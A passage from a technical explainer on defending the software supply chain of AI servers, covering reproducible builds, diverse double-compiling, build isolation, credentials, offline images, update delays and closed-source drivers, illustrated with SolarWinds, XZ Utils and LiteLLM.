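Provenance would probably not have exposed Sunspot either. The build server would have recorded the source version that developers had approved, and Sunspot swapped the source code afterwards.

A build is reproducible if independent builders who use the same source and tools get bit-for-bit identical files. The builders compare hashes of their results, and a mismatch means that something changed in at least one build.

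Suppose SolarWinds had compiled each release a second time on a separate server with different administrators and credentials. Unless the intruders had also reached that server, the two results would have differed and the company could have stopped the release. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

The main difficulty is that two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Compilers often write the current time or a folder name into a program, and files can end up in a different order. Developers have to remove these differences before comparing builds. If an image has 1,000 packages and 5% of them still differ, someone has to check 50 packages by hand, and an intruder's change could be among them.

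Reproducible builds don't stop Thompson's attack if all the builders use the same altered compiler. David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling, which he described in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral thesis. It needs the suspect compiler, its source code, and a second compiler from an unrelated origin.

1. The tester compiles the source with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source describes, although its bits differ from those of the suspect one.
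2. The tester uses this new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. The tester compares the final result with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and originally compiled itself from this source, the two files should be identical. A backdoor of Thompson's kind would make them differ, unless the second compiler contained the same backdoor. The test requires reproducible compilation, and it shows only that the compiler matches its source, so it would miss a backdoor in the source itself, which would appear in both files.

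The table applies these checks, and the two-person approval discussed next, to three of the attacks.

| Defence | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the signature | Would not have exposed it | Would not have exposed it, because a maintainer made the release | Unlikely to have exposed it, because the official pipeline made the release |
| Comparing provenance with the expected source | Probably would not have exposed it | Might have exposed a release archive that differed from the repository | Would have exposed it |
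| Reproducible builds | Would have exposed it, with a clean second builder | Would have exposed it only if builders started from the public repository | Would have exposed it, if builders started from the genuine source |
| Diverse double-compiling | Would not have exposed it, because the compiler was genuine | Would not have exposed it | Would not have exposed it |
| Two-person approval | Would not have stopped it, because nobody submitted the change | Might have stopped it | Did not stop it |

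### Protecting the build

A scheduled task started Sunspot each time the build server restarted. If SolarWinds had used a new virtual machine for every build and deleted it afterwards, the intruders would have had to get in again before each release.

A throwaway build machine also starts from an image, so an intruder who alters that image gets back in with every build. Operators can keep this image small, change it rarely, and build it reproducibly. They also have to watch what each new machine loads from earlier jobs. Build systems often keep downloaded packages and half-finished results in a shared cache, and malicious code planted there would outlast the machine. TanStack purged its caches after the May attack, according to InfoQ (2026).

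Deleting the machine also doesn't help if malware needs only a few seconds to steal a credential. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new cloud tokens "is itself a credential". He recommends making credentials expire within an hour and blocking connections to any destination that isn't on an approved list. Keeping the credentials for publishing releases separate from the rest of the build also helps. In March, LiteLLM ran all its build steps in a shared environment, so the malicious scanner could reach those credentials.

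LiteLLM then introduced a new pipeline with isolated environments, according to its *Security Update* (2026). This did not prevent the October attack, in which the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release pipeline, a second engineer's to approve the release, and a third's to delete records of the work.

Two-person approval therefore shows only that two accounts were used to approve the change. The attacker had apparently stolen tokens that let him act as the engineers without their passwords. For changes to an image or its pipeline, the operator could require each person to touch a physical security key, which an attacker with only a stolen token can't do. The second person also needs to see exactly what changed. A list of the files that differ between the old and new images is much easier to review than the whole image.

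If every current image is suspect, the operator needs an older one that an intruder couldn't have changed. Offline copies serve this purpose, and the Trusted Sources requirement in NIST's 2025 draft gives offline storage as an example. The copies need to go back far enough to predate the compromise. SolarWinds' altered updates went out about nine months before the tampering was discovered, so a company that kept only its last four weekly images would have had no clean one. Keeping weekly images for two months and monthly ones for two years takes about 30 copies.

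An old image also lacks recent patches, so before the hosts go online, the operator has to add them from a source the intruder didn't affect. Investigators can also use old images to find the first compromised one. With 52 weekly images and a reliable test for the foothold, this takes six tests if they halve the range each time.

### Updating at once or waiting

Fast rebuilding spreads a malicious package as quickly as it spreads a patch. Waiting before using a new release gives others time to find the problem. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI removed the first bad version after 31 minutes and the second about eight minutes after its upload. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that in October, researchers detected a malicious package from Tensorlake, a platform for running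 AI agents, about 11 minutes after publication.

| Attack | Time before discovery | Would a one-day wait have been enough? | Would a one-week wait have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensorlake | 11 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, first version | 31 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | 40 minutes to 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | Under 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| XZ Utils | About 5 weeks | No | No |
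| SolarWinds | About 9 months | No | No |

A short wait would also not have stopped the packages that Infosecurity Magazine describes, because the campaign had been running since 25 September and the packages were still available on 2 December. In these examples, waiting a week would have stopped no more than waiting a day.

Waiting would be less useful if everyone did it and nobody was left to discover the malware. In the Microsoft case, though, three security companies caught the bad versions by analysing the package, which doesn't require ordinary users to install it first. But Freund noticed the XZ Utils backdoor on a machine that was running it.

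Waiting to deploy a new image delays patches. With weekly rotation, a host gets a patch an average of 3.5 days after the patch enters the image. A one-day wait raises this to 4.5 days, and a one-week wait raises it to 10.5. Attackers often exploit a flaw before the patch exists, so delaying an urgent fix by a week could easily cause more break-ins than it prevents.

A reasonable rule is to wait a day or two before installing ordinary updates, and longer for packages that are new to the image. If an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, the operator can skip the wait, have someone review the changed code, and rebuild the exposed hosts first. Paulsen suggests installing packages from an internal mirror, a server that holds only approved versions, where the operator can also apply the waiting period. But the mirror then supplies packages for every image, and OpenAI's package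 server was partly a mirror, so the mirror needs at least as much protection as the hosts.

### Drivers and other programs without source code

Operators can't apply reproducible builds to software that comes without source code, and AI servers need a good deal of it. NVIDIA publishes the source code for the kernel part of its Linux GPU driver, but not for the accompanying libraries that AI programs use or for the GPU's firmware. Drives, network cards and BMCs usually need closed firmware as well.

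An operator can check the maker's signature on these files and compare their hashes with those of the files other customers received. The comparison could reveal a version meant for one victim. It would not have revealed the SolarWinds backdoor, because thousands of customers received the same altered updates.

A malicious GPU driver could read model weights directly from GPU memory. Operators can reduce the risk by updating drivers only when they need a fix or a feature, and by giving each new version a longer trial than other software. They can also limit how fast each host sends data out, and enforce the limit on separate network equipment so that a malicious driver on the host can't switch it off.
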